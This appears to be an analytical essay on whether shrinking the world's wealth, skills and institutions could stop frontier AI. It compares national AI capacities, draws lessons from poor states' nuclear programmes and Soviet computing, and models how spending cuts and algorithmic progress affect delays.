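The UAE has capital but lacks a domestic supply of chips and specialists. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a survey of national AI programmes by two University of Surrey researchers. That is about a quarter of the country's annual GDP. The UAE has released the Falcon family of open-weight models and plans a five-gigawatt data centre campus. The climate has not prevented this work, although *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a single cluster of 1,024 chips there uses 34.3 million litres of water a year. The chips and much of the expertise are American, and to get them the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

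South Korea has nearly everything it needs to build a frontier AI system except enough compute. It spends heavily on research, makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory and files more AI patents per person than any other country. A group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, as part of a government programme. According to CNAS, the group used at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. The H200 does arithmetic at about the same rate as the H100, so Colossus 2 could in principle do the same amount of computation in under two hours. South Korea doesn't have the money to buy a thousand times more compute.

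France has excellent mathematicians, reliable courts and plenty of nuclear power. It also has Mistral, whose open-weight models are among those that other countries' projects most often build on. It mainly lacks investors willing to risk tens of billions of dollars on one developer, and even with them, Europe would have to import the chips. Epoch AI describes the role of France, Germany and Japan in large AI clusters as marginal. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the European Union hopes to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, while Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 newer ones.

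India has a very large supply of engineers and 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country. It is one of the few countries with working government programmes for all three of compute, models and data. Its best-known national models, such as Sarvam, are designed for Indian languages and public services. It depends on other countries for chips and much of its capital. Google has committed $15 billion to India, and the UAE is financing a supercomputer there. These investments increase the compute that India hosts, but they don't give it a frontier developer.

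Uganda, which the UN classes as a least developed country, lacks almost every input. Its national model project builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. CNAS recorded no government-backed compute project in sub-Saharan Africa until 2026, when Ghana and South Africa began the first. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for its project, enough to buy about 140 H100s at mid-2025 prices, and plans to serve about 100 users in the first year. The region also has very few researchers, so even if Uganda were given chips, it would have too few people to use them.

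The proposal describes a country that can't build frontier AI because it is short of capital, educated people and dependable law. Of Uganda, France, South Korea and the UAE, only Uganda fits that description. France and South Korea have all three, but not on a large enough scale. The UAE has more capital for its size than either, but can't buy the best chips without another government's permission.

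### No country holds every stage

The leaders depend on others too. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), from the University of Cambridge, divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium and chip design to data centres. It records which elements each country's companies supply and which are produced on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one element is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while Vietnam hosts the production of four, including chip assembly and testing.

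American and Chinese companies supply several elements in most or all of the layers. Many countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia appear in only one or two. But CNAS concludes that no country, including the United States, can control everything that goes into frontier AI. American developers rely on Taiwan to make their chips and on other countries for some of the chipmaking machines.

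Frontier AI therefore depends on more countries than the ones that build it. Taiwan and South Korea have no frontier developer, but a collapse in either would stop much of the world's chip production. Kremer's model fits this supply chain well, because a failure at one stage wastes good work at the others. If every country had to supply itself, no country, however rich, could build at today's frontier for years.

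### Lokshin's test of institutions

The figures so far reflect capital and education, but the rule of law is harder to isolate. The most direct test is *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), by the World Bank economist Michael Lokshin. He asked whether developing countries with cheap electricity could earn money by selling compute abroad, much as others export aluminium or oil.

Lokshin built a model of trade in compute and fitted it to data on 85 countries. It works in three steps:

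1. It estimates what an hour of computing on one chip would cost in each country, from the prices of hardware, electricity and the data centre itself. It also corrects for energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are.
2. It adds what it costs to sell across a border. One part is the delay when data travels a long way. Another is a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost that arises when a buyer distrusts the seller's country.
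3. Buyers choose the cheapest supplier after these additions, up to the amount that each country has the capacity to provide.

In simplified form:

delivered cost = production cost × (1 + cost of delay) × (1 + sovereignty premium)

Hardware makes up about 90 percent of the production cost and sells at the same price worldwide. Electricity and climate can affect only the rest, so production costs differ by 12 to 20 percent between countries. Suppose something that costs a dollar to produce in the United States costs 85 cents elsewhere. A sovereignty premium of 18 percent raises the 85 cents to slightly more than a dollar, which eliminates the advantage. When Lokshin added these premiums, distrust among buyers in rich countries eliminated nearly all the exports that low-cost producers could otherwise have made.

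Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Among developing countries, investors have put the most into Malaysia, India and Brazil, which rank in the middle on cost. If Kyrgyzstan used its 5 megawatts as efficiently as Colossus 2 does, it could power the equivalent of about 6,000 H100s, but nobody has paid for the chips. SK Telecom's group used several times fewer for A.X K1.

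Financing explains much of this. Large American cloud companies borrow cheaply, while a local operator in a poor country has to offer lenders and investors a much higher return. Lokshin calculates that a gap of 10 percentage points adds about $0.29 to the cost of running one chip for an hour. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure: on a debt of $25,000 per chip, another 10 percentage points of interest costs $2,500 a year, or about $0.29 for each of the year's 8,760 hours. This is roughly four times the difference in electricity cost among the twenty cheapest producers, so no discount on power could make up for it.

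Lokshin concludes that the binding constraint is institutional credibility, by which he means data rules that courts enforce, stable regulation, power contracts that buyers can trust, access to finance and good political relations with the buyers' governments. Using a separate model of data centre costs, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also finds that electricity prices matter less than certainty. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a company would do better to pay double the usual price for power than to open a year later.

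Kyrgyzstan's electricity is cheap but scarce, which a price comparison can hide. The country bans cryptocurrency mining because it uses too much power, according to a speech quoted in bne IntelliNews' *AI consuming more electricity than Kyrgyzstan, conference hears*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) names electricity, internet connections and policy as the limits on data centres in Central Asia. Better courts alone would therefore not make Kyrgyzstan a large exporter of compute.

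Lokshin's result is useful but indirect evidence about the rule of law. The size of the premiums depends partly on his assumptions about how buyers respond to distrust. His idea of credibility also combines law with finance and foreign policy, so a country with excellent courts but a hostile relationship with Washington would do badly. And he models the sale of compute rather than the development of AI, which is the subject of the proposal. A government that trains a model for its own use doesn't need foreign customers to trust it with their data, though it still has to persuade someone to sell it chips and perhaps lend it money.

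Building frontier AI does not appear to require the full rule of law, with limits on the government itself. Predictable treatment of investors may be enough. China's courts, for example, don't bind the ruling party, and Western buyers often distrust its data centres, but it has a large home market, domestic lenders and a government that supports the industry.

### Access without the ability to build

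Countries that can't build frontier AI still use it, usually over the internet from American companies, and they can lose access suddenly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. This account comes from Woodward and Rogoyski, who rely on a law firm's summary and an industry group's analysis of the order. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning. The American government then made exceptions for some trusted partners.

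An open-weight model is harder to take back. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. British and American government institutes compared its hacking ability with that of the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first entry to full control, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. In a harder test on 41 recent flaws in a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models succeeded on about 20 of the flaws. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference.

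Running such a model takes far fewer resources than building it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, about the combined memory of 20 H200 chips, which a university could own. Serving a whole country would take far more chips, but Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a useful national capacity at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for frontier training.

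Some countries can't do even this for now. Only 39 countries host a public cloud region (a group of data centres that rents computing to outside customers), and only 30 of these offer the type of chip that AI needs, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Countries without a cloud region can rent computing from abroad, but another government may cut them off.

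Having access to a model also doesn't give a country the ability to build one. To produce a better model than Kimi K3, a country would need most of the compute, people and money that Moonshot needed, and Moonshot also had several years of its own work to build on.

### How well development level predicts frontier capability

A country's level of development, which includes income per person, education, infrastructure and institutions, is a fairly good guide to whether it has data centres. High-income countries have 77 percent of the world's rentable data centre space, according to World Bank figures that Lokshin quotes. Development is a poor guide to whether a country builds frontier AI, since China does so as a middle-income country and Switzerland, one of the richest in the world, does not.

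Total size does better, because the cost of a frontier model is the same whether a country has nine million people or a billion. What a country can afford is roughly:

budget = population × income per person × share of income spent on AI

The table shows what share of its GDP each country would need to spend on compute to match Anthropic, which currently spends about $40 billion a year. The GDP figures are rounded from International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025.

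| Country | GDP per person | Total GDP | $40 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $89,000 | $30.6 trillion | 0.13% |
| China | $14,000 | $19.4 trillion | 0.2% |
| India | $2,800 | $4.1 trillion | 1% |
| France | $49,000 | $3.4 trillion | 1.2% |
| South Korea | $36,000 | $1.9 trillion | 2% |
| Switzerland | $111,000 | $1 trillion | 4% |
| UAE | $51,000 | $0.6 trillion | 7% |
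| Uganda | $1,300 | $0.06 trillion | about 60% |

Matching one American company's compute would cost South Korea about two-fifths of its total current research spending. India would have to spend a larger share of its income than its region spends on all research. Switzerland's income per person is about eight times China's, but it would have to spend about twenty times as large a share of its income as China would.

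The comparison is rough because companies pay for most frontier AI and raise money from investors in many countries. A Chinese developer can also follow the leaders for less than $40 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, yet one Chinese company produced Kimi K3.

A large economy is not enough either. The European Union's economy is about as large as China's, its people are much richer on average, and its courts are more independent. Yet the AI Index counts only two notable models from all of Europe in 2025. The EU's members have separate budgets and capital markets, industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as in the United States, and Europe has no company like Google or Amazon that can pay for data centres from the profits of an existing business. These differences concern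 how a society uses its inputs, so they would not show up in a count of its capital, graduates and courts.

Two countries at or near the frontier are too few to separate these explanations statistically. But China shows that a large enough country can get there with a middle income per person. Reducing the income of small rich countries would remove few frontier developers, since almost none are there, though in Taiwan or South Korea it would threaten the supply of chips. To stop frontier AI this way, a general limit would have to reduce the total resources available to developers in the United States and China.

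## Can a poor or weakly governed country build advanced technology anyway?

A country can be poor on average and still pay for one very large project. China, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons while most of their people were poor. They are the strongest evidence that countries short of capital, educated people and dependable law can still develop advanced technology. Other states with weak institutions tried and failed, some with far more money.

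### Three poor countries that built nuclear weapons

China began its nuclear weapons programme in 1955 and tested a bomb in October 1964. Its income per person that year was about $86, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for China*. The work continued through an economic collapse and a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Income per person fell by 31 percent after inflation between 1960 and 1962, based on the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for China*. China had 685,000 university students in 1964, according to Tooze's *China in 1983, a miracle waiting to happen?*, or about one for every thousand people.

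China's bomb programme took a small share of a large economy. In the essay *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, Barnett (1966), an American army officer, estimated that the programme cost $2.5 billion up to the first test. This was about 0.7 percent of China's output in those years, rising to about 1 percent in 1964. Barnett worked from American prices, and the other estimates he collected range from $250 million to nearly $7 billion. He calculated that $2.4 billion would have bought 38 fertiliser plants, enough to meet a low estimate of China's entire fertiliser need.

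Much of the foundation for China's nuclear weapons programme came from the Soviet Union. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) describes how Soviet specialists helped China build a research reactor, look for uranium and train scientists from 1954. From 1957 they also helped directly with weapons. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted Mao Zedong's political support in return. The two governments then fell out, and the last Soviet nuclear advisers left in August 1960. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had already told the responsible ministry to cut back some programmes and concentrate on the most urgent problems, and he called on every sector of the economy to support the project. The work took five years from 1959, three fewer than he had planned.

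*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* concludes that China did not depend on Soviet aid, because it was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviet Union withdrew its support in 1960. But Shen and Xia think the withdrawal, though it may have slowed China considerably, came too late to stop it, since Soviet aid in the 1950s had already helped China set up a complete nuclear industry.

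Pakistan started its nuclear weapons program in 1972. Its income per person was about $142 in 1968, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Pakistan*, and still only around $500 when it tested weapons in 1998. The government gave the engineer A. Q. Khan a laboratory outside the ordinary bureaucracy, with its own budget and its own purchasing agents abroad. Khan had stolen information from a European nuclear fuel consortium he worked for in the Netherlands, and Pakistan also had help from China.

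North Korea started around 1980 and took 29 years to achieve even a minimally successful nuclear test. It publishes no reliable income figures, but United Nations estimates for the late 2000s are around $500 to $600 per person. American government estimates suggest it spends about a quarter of its output on the armed forces. Soviet institutes trained its first nuclear scientists, and Khan later sold it equipment. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans suggested that foreign economic aid may have kept the government in power long enough to finish, and he called the result "measly". In 2017, North Korea tested a far more powerful weapon and missiles that could cross an ocean.

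All three countries drew on earlier work by richer or more advanced countries. AI Impacts counts only the United States and France as having developed nuclear weapons independently.

### Why most recent nuclear programmes failed or took decades

*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans, 2012) makes the best-known case that weak institutions hold such projects back. Hymans lists 17 countries whose leaders committed to building a nuclear bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, after about 17 years on average. Six had given up, and Iran had not finished. One would have expected later projects to go faster, because the science had become public and the equipment easier to buy.

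Money does not explain why some countries succeeded in building nuclear weapons and others failed. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, calculates that the countries that succeeded had an average income of $3,773 per person when they started, compared with $5,520 for those that failed, in 1990 prices. He argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promised not to build nuclear weapons, does not explain the difference either, because its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, about twenty years after weapons projects began to slow.

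His explanation is management. In states with a professional civil service, officials and scientists can make technical decisions without much interference. In what political scientists call neopatrimonial states, power belongs to a ruler and the people around him, who can overrule or punish anyone. The scientists then hide problems and avoid decisions. Hymans gives several examples:

- In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the programme in the 1980s. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, tells how Kamel asked an engineer when an essential machine would be ready. The engineer thought two years, was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and a costly part cracked on the first test run. Iraq spent about $1 billion over ten years without producing any usable material.
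- Libya bought nearly everything Khan had for sale. When it gave up in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.
- Yugoslavia sent young scientists to Western laboratories for training, and thousands of its scientists and engineers emigrated.
- Argentina's president, Juan Perón, gave a secret fusion laboratory to Ronald Richter, a physicist with no peer-reviewed publications. In 1951 Perón announced a breakthrough that had not happened.

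China looks like an exception, because it built a nuclear bomb even though Mao often overruled experts. Hymans credits the project's head, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the scientists and described himself as their servant. Nie finished two years before the Cultural Revolution began, and Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would not have finished in time. By 1970, according to Tooze, China had only 48,000 university students left.

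Bad management of this kind may be hard to fix. Later research on Iraq and Libya, described in War on the Rocks, concludes that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi deliberately weakened their states' institutions because strong ones could have threatened their hold on power.

Hymans relies mainly on case studies, but he also compared the projects with an index of government capacity, which runs from −1 to 2 and which he calls crude. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), he corrected the correlation between the index and the projects' efficiency from 0.77 to −0.57. A correlation of that size means the index accounts for about a third of the variation in efficiency between projects.

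Two reviewers in the roundtable doubted parts of the argument. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union ran the second-fastest programme in history under Stalin, and that the United States, which ran the fastest, scores only moderately on the index. He thought Hymans had dismissed political will too quickly, since the Americans were fighting a world war. Gaurav Kampani noted that Saddam Hussein largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. Kampani blamed a shortage of skilled workers and industry, and asked why the same government had succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional people or circumstances can overcome.

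Fuhrmann lists ten countries that scored 0.5 or less on the index. Four of them built a bomb (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea), compared with six of the seven that scored higher. The pattern is fairly clear, but seventeen cases can't settle the question, especially as some countries stopped for other reasons. South Korea, for example, gave up under American pressure.

A 40 percent success rate is high if the goal is to stop a technology everywhere. If five such states tried independently at that rate, the chance that all five would fail is about 8 percent (0.6^5).

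Hymans's evidence also bears more on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, than on the rule of law. He warns against confusing professional administration with legal limits on the government. Stalin's Soviet Union had professional administration, at least in physics, but no legal limits on the government.

### Why the Soviet Union fell behind in computing

The Soviet Union had many scientists and could direct people and money to a project as forcefully as any state in history. It started well in computing. Sergei Lebedev's group in Kyiv had one of continental Europe's first electronic computers running by 1951. His later BESM-6 could do about a million operations a second, and Soviet scientists thought highly of it. It went into production in 1968, but factories were still making the same model in 1987.

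In the late 1960s the government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

Historians and economists have proposed several reasons for the lag. Planners judged factories by output, so a manager who stopped the line to introduce a better model risked missing the target. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978), by N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman, described how computer makers gave users little support, so users often had to write their own software and do their own repairs. *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), by Benjamin Peters, attributes the failure of a planned national computer network to competing ministries that would not share control.

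Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) describes why the Soviet chip industry lagged behind the American one. Soviet officials ordered engineers to copy American designs exactly, but the number of components on a leading chip was doubling about every two years, so a copy was out of date by the time it worked. The Soviet industry also sold mostly to the military, while American firms sold to millions of consumers and used the profits to pay for the next generation of chips. American firms could buy from specialists in Japan and Europe, while Soviet firms had to smuggle much of what they needed.

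The Soviet Union succeeded with the bomb but not in computing because the two tasks are different. A bomb project ends once the weapon works, and its only customer will pay almost any price. In computing, the country had to improve its products every year and make them cheaply, in large numbers, for users with many different needs.

### China's route to frontier AI

China's AI industry is the most important modern case because China has reached or nearly reached the frontier, though it is poorer and has a weaker rule of law than many countries that have not. Its income per person is about $14,000, less than half of South Korea's and less than a third of France's. The World Justice Project, an American organisation that surveys households and legal experts, ranked China about 95th of 142 countries for the rule of law in 2024, with France and South Korea near 20th and the UAE near 40th. China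 scored worst on limits to government power and basic rights, and much better on public order and civil courts.

A few years ago, some forecasters thought weak rule of law would hold China back. *China-AI forecasts*, a forum post written when the best Chinese models were roughly level with GPT-3.5, judged it very unlikely that China could seriously challenge American AI companies without reforms to the rule of law. The author noted that, leaving aside oil states and very small countries, all of the world's 53 rich countries have at least basic rule by law. That pattern was a poor guide to whether China could build leading AI, though it may still help predict whether China becomes rich.

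One reader of the post replied that China's average income per person was the wrong figure to use. Eight coastal provinces and cities produce half of the country's output. They have 480 million people, more than the European Union, and an income per person of about $18,000, close to that of the poorer high-income countries.

Size is probably the main reason that China could do this and South Korea could not, but India and the EU are large too. China also has a protected home market. The government blocks many American internet services, so companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance grew large without competing against them and could pay for AI out of their profits.

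China also trains enough engineers to staff several competing developers. In a 2025 Hoover Institution study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of the researchers behind the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

State direction has had mixed results in China. It has produced plenty of electricity, with reserve capacity never dropping below 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But China is furthest behind in chips, where the state has been most involved. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip company, went into bankruptcy proceedings in 2021, and a participant in the forum discussion blamed corruption rather than a lack of money. Private companies built China's best-known AI models. DeepSeek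 grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot AI began as a start-up. Unlike Soviet computer factories, these companies have to compete for users and staff.

The Next Web reports that private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025 and $285.9 billion into American AI. The Chinese figure leaves out state investment funds, so the true ratio is smaller than 23 to 1.

The same article puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The leading American model had a score of 1,503 and the leading Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means little, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. A difference of 39 points means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time:

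1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

So the two were nearly equal in ordinary conversation, but the gap is wider on harder work. In the British and American hacking tests of July 2026, the best American models got much further than Moonshot's Kimi K3. China is close behind the frontier, probably by months, but it has not stayed ahead for long.

### The dispute over distillation

Part of China's progress comes from distilling American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which costs much less than discovering how to produce them. Many companies distill their own models, and the practice is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competitors.

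In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

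The second view seems more likely. A company still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use another model's answers, and many richer countries with access to the same American models have not produced a model like Kimi K3. But nobody outside the companies knows how much the copied answers contributed.

How much Chinese developers depend on distillation affects whether lowering technical capability could stop advanced AI. If they depend on it mainly, they can follow a leader closely but would slow down if the leader stopped. But if they rely mainly on their own engineers and chips, a middle-income country could push the frontier forward by itself.

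### Would concentrated effort be enough for AI?

A government can concentrate money and its best people on one project even when the national average is low. Barnett estimates that China spent about 1 percent of its output on the atomic bomb in 1964. The same share of India's output today would roughly cover Anthropic's spending on compute. Considering money alone, India could therefore pay for a frontier developer if its government made it a high enough priority.

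However, it would have to spend most of that money abroad. A nuclear programme can make what it needs in small quantities at enormous cost, but the most advanced chips come from factories that cost more than $20 billion each. Their owners recover that money by selling chips for phones and computers worldwide. China has invested far more in chips than any poor country could, and it still can't make enough. A poor country that concentrated on AI would therefore have to buy foreign chips, which works only while someone makes them and agrees to sell.

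Chipmaking depends on many firms in many places, so it would probably suffer early if incomes and institutions declined everywhere. A determined government could not replace that whole network by giving one laboratory a large budget. This gives some support to the proposal to reduce the world's technical capability.

On the other hand, a general decline would remove one of the Soviet Union's main difficulties. Soviet engineers fell behind because American companies kept moving ahead. In a general decline, a state could work towards a fixed frontier for twenty or thirty years, as Pakistan and North Korea did with the bomb. The state would also have the chips already in data centres, for as long as they lasted.

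### Would it work without a richer world to learn from?

China, Pakistan and North Korea had foreign teachers, equipment or designs, so they don't show that a poor country could have built the bomb in a world where every country was poor. The history of early computers gives a little more evidence. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) compares how several countries began to forecast the weather by computer after the Second World War. Japan was so poor that many of the graduate students involved worked as tutors to support themselves. One of the group spent two years at Princeton with the American pioneers, and the Japanese quickly published good research, but they could not produce regular forecasts until 1959, when the weather agency installed an IBM computer. Almost a dozen of the students emigrated to the United States.

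In 1948 the American government signalled that it would restrict computer exports, so a Swedish state agency built its own computers, and in 1953 Sweden briefly had the fastest one in the world. The Swedes borrowed heavily from a Princeton design. When the United States relaxed its controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM destroyed much of the Swedish industry. Import restrictions can therefore push a capable country to invent more. But Sweden was rich and had come through the Second World War undamaged, and a small team could still build a leading computer in 1953.

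A country can lead in technology without a richer country to import it from, as Britain did in the Industrial Revolution, and without being rich by modern standards. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, American income per person in 1942, when the atomic bomb project began, was about the same as China's in the mid-2010s. But the United States had a large economy, many of the world's best physicists, including refugees from Europe, and a government that spent about $2 billion on this one project.

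## How far would the world economy have to shrink to stop frontier AI?

A depression like that of the 1930s would probably delay frontier AI by months or a couple of years. Developers have been raising their spending on training runs so fast that they would soon make up the loss. A general limit would stop them only if it cut off their funding permanently or shrank the economy so far that nobody could afford to make advanced chips.

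### How long a one-off cut would delay training runs

Suppose spending on the largest training run grows by a factor of g every year, and a shock leaves only a fraction f of it. Spending must then grow by a factor of 1/f to get back to its old level, which takes:

delay in years = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If spending normally doubles every year (g = 2) and a shock halves it (f = 0.5), the delay is one year.

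Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the latest estimate of g, 3.5. Woodward and Rogoyski give a range of 2 to 3.5. Poleg's chart shows a tenfold rise between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026, a factor of about 2 a year, which fits the low end of that range. The chart may miss some expensive runs, since leading companies now disclose little about them.

| Spending left after the shock | Delay if g = 3.5 | Delay if g = 2 |
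|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months | 1 year |
| 10% | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 1% | 3.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 0.1% | 5.5 years | 10 years |

American output fell by more than a quarter in the Great Depression. A proportional fall in AI spending would delay frontier AI by about three to five months.

The formula assumes a single cut, a fixed share of output going to AI, and growth that then resumes at its old rate. The fixed share probably understates the fall in AI spending, because investment usually falls much further than output in a slump. American private investment fell by more than four-fifths in the Depression. A fall of 80 percent in AI spending would delay frontier AI by 1.3 to 2.3 years.

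On the other hand, the formula overstates the delay in AI capabilities, because chips and methods keep improving while spending recovers. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Suppose spending grows 3.5-fold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Together, the three rates multiply to a gain of almost 16-fold a year. A 90 percent cut in spending would then delay a given capability by about 10 months, though spending would take 22 months to recover.

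The most important assumption is that growth resumes. As long as it does, almost no cut in spending is deep enough to stop AI. To delay AI by 20 years at g = 2, spending would have to fall to about a millionth of its present level, or a few hundred dollars for the largest training run.

Spending can't grow this fast for long, though. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the industry's total because they have taken a larger share of its chips. Once they use most of the chips, total investment would have to more than double each year for their compute to keep growing fourfold a year. Josh You thinks that would be possible only if AI sped up economic growth dramatically.

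A shock would delay a slower-growing industry for longer. If spending grew by only 20 percent a year, halving it would set the industry back 3.8 years, and cutting it by 90 percent would set it back nearly 13.

### What would happen if spending never recovered

The proposal is meant to hold technical capability down, so a permanent freeze is a better test of it than a temporary cut. With spending frozen, developers would depend on better chips and algorithmic progress.

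A widely used estimate from 2024 is that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 64 in four years, which would more than offset a 98 percent cut in a developer's compute.

Some other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that implies a halving time of six months, and a study of open models that implies seven and a half months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, also from 2024 research.

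Newer estimates are higher and less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho puts the rate at around 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

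| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Gain over four years at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2× | 16× |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8× | 64× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 10,000× |
| High end of MIRI's range | 60× | 13 million× |

The estimates differ so widely partly because researchers have little data. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and tests of ability soon become too easy for comparing models over many years. Ho also admits that one of his papers wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. He adds that another researcher thinks the true rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper found.

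MIRI's figure also mostly reflects developers catching up with the frontier rather than advancing it. It tracks the least compute any developer has used to reach a level of ability, and others had already reached most of those levels. Catching up is easier because a developer can distill a stronger model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of an older model's abilities using 3 percent of the training compute. If AI stopped advancing worldwide, developers at the frontier would have no stronger model to distill.

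### Why algorithmic progress would slow with less compute

None of these rates would stay constant in a freeze, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments take compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so researchers could not have found them on small models and then scaled them up.

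Some methods also help only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Drawing on other research, they estimated that the untested improvements added less than another 10-fold.

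The researchers found most of the missing gain by testing models of different sizes. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolated that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data produced 88 percent of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more as compute grows. Much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas therefore came from using more compute, and that part would end if compute were frozen.

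The experiments were tiny by current standards, and Ho points out that the study extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude of compute. He thinks better training data explains much of the remaining progress. Models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which fits his view better. Developers could probably keep improving their data during a freeze, so progress would slow rather than end.

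Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the dependence on experiments into an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The left side is how fast efficiency improves. A larger β means each further percentage gain is harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A soon grows at a steady rate proportional to it.

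The equation also gives a rough estimate of what a freeze would do. With E constant and β = 1, efficiency rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage. If it starts out rising fast enough to halve the compute needed every eight months, it would grow about 5-fold in four years instead of 64-fold. Nobody knows the true value of β, but the gain would be about 9-fold if β is 0.5 and about 3-fold if it is 2. So developers who permanently lost 90 percent of their compute would probably still be below their old level after four years, since the cut would slow their research even more than a freeze would.

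### Forecasts with slower growth in compute

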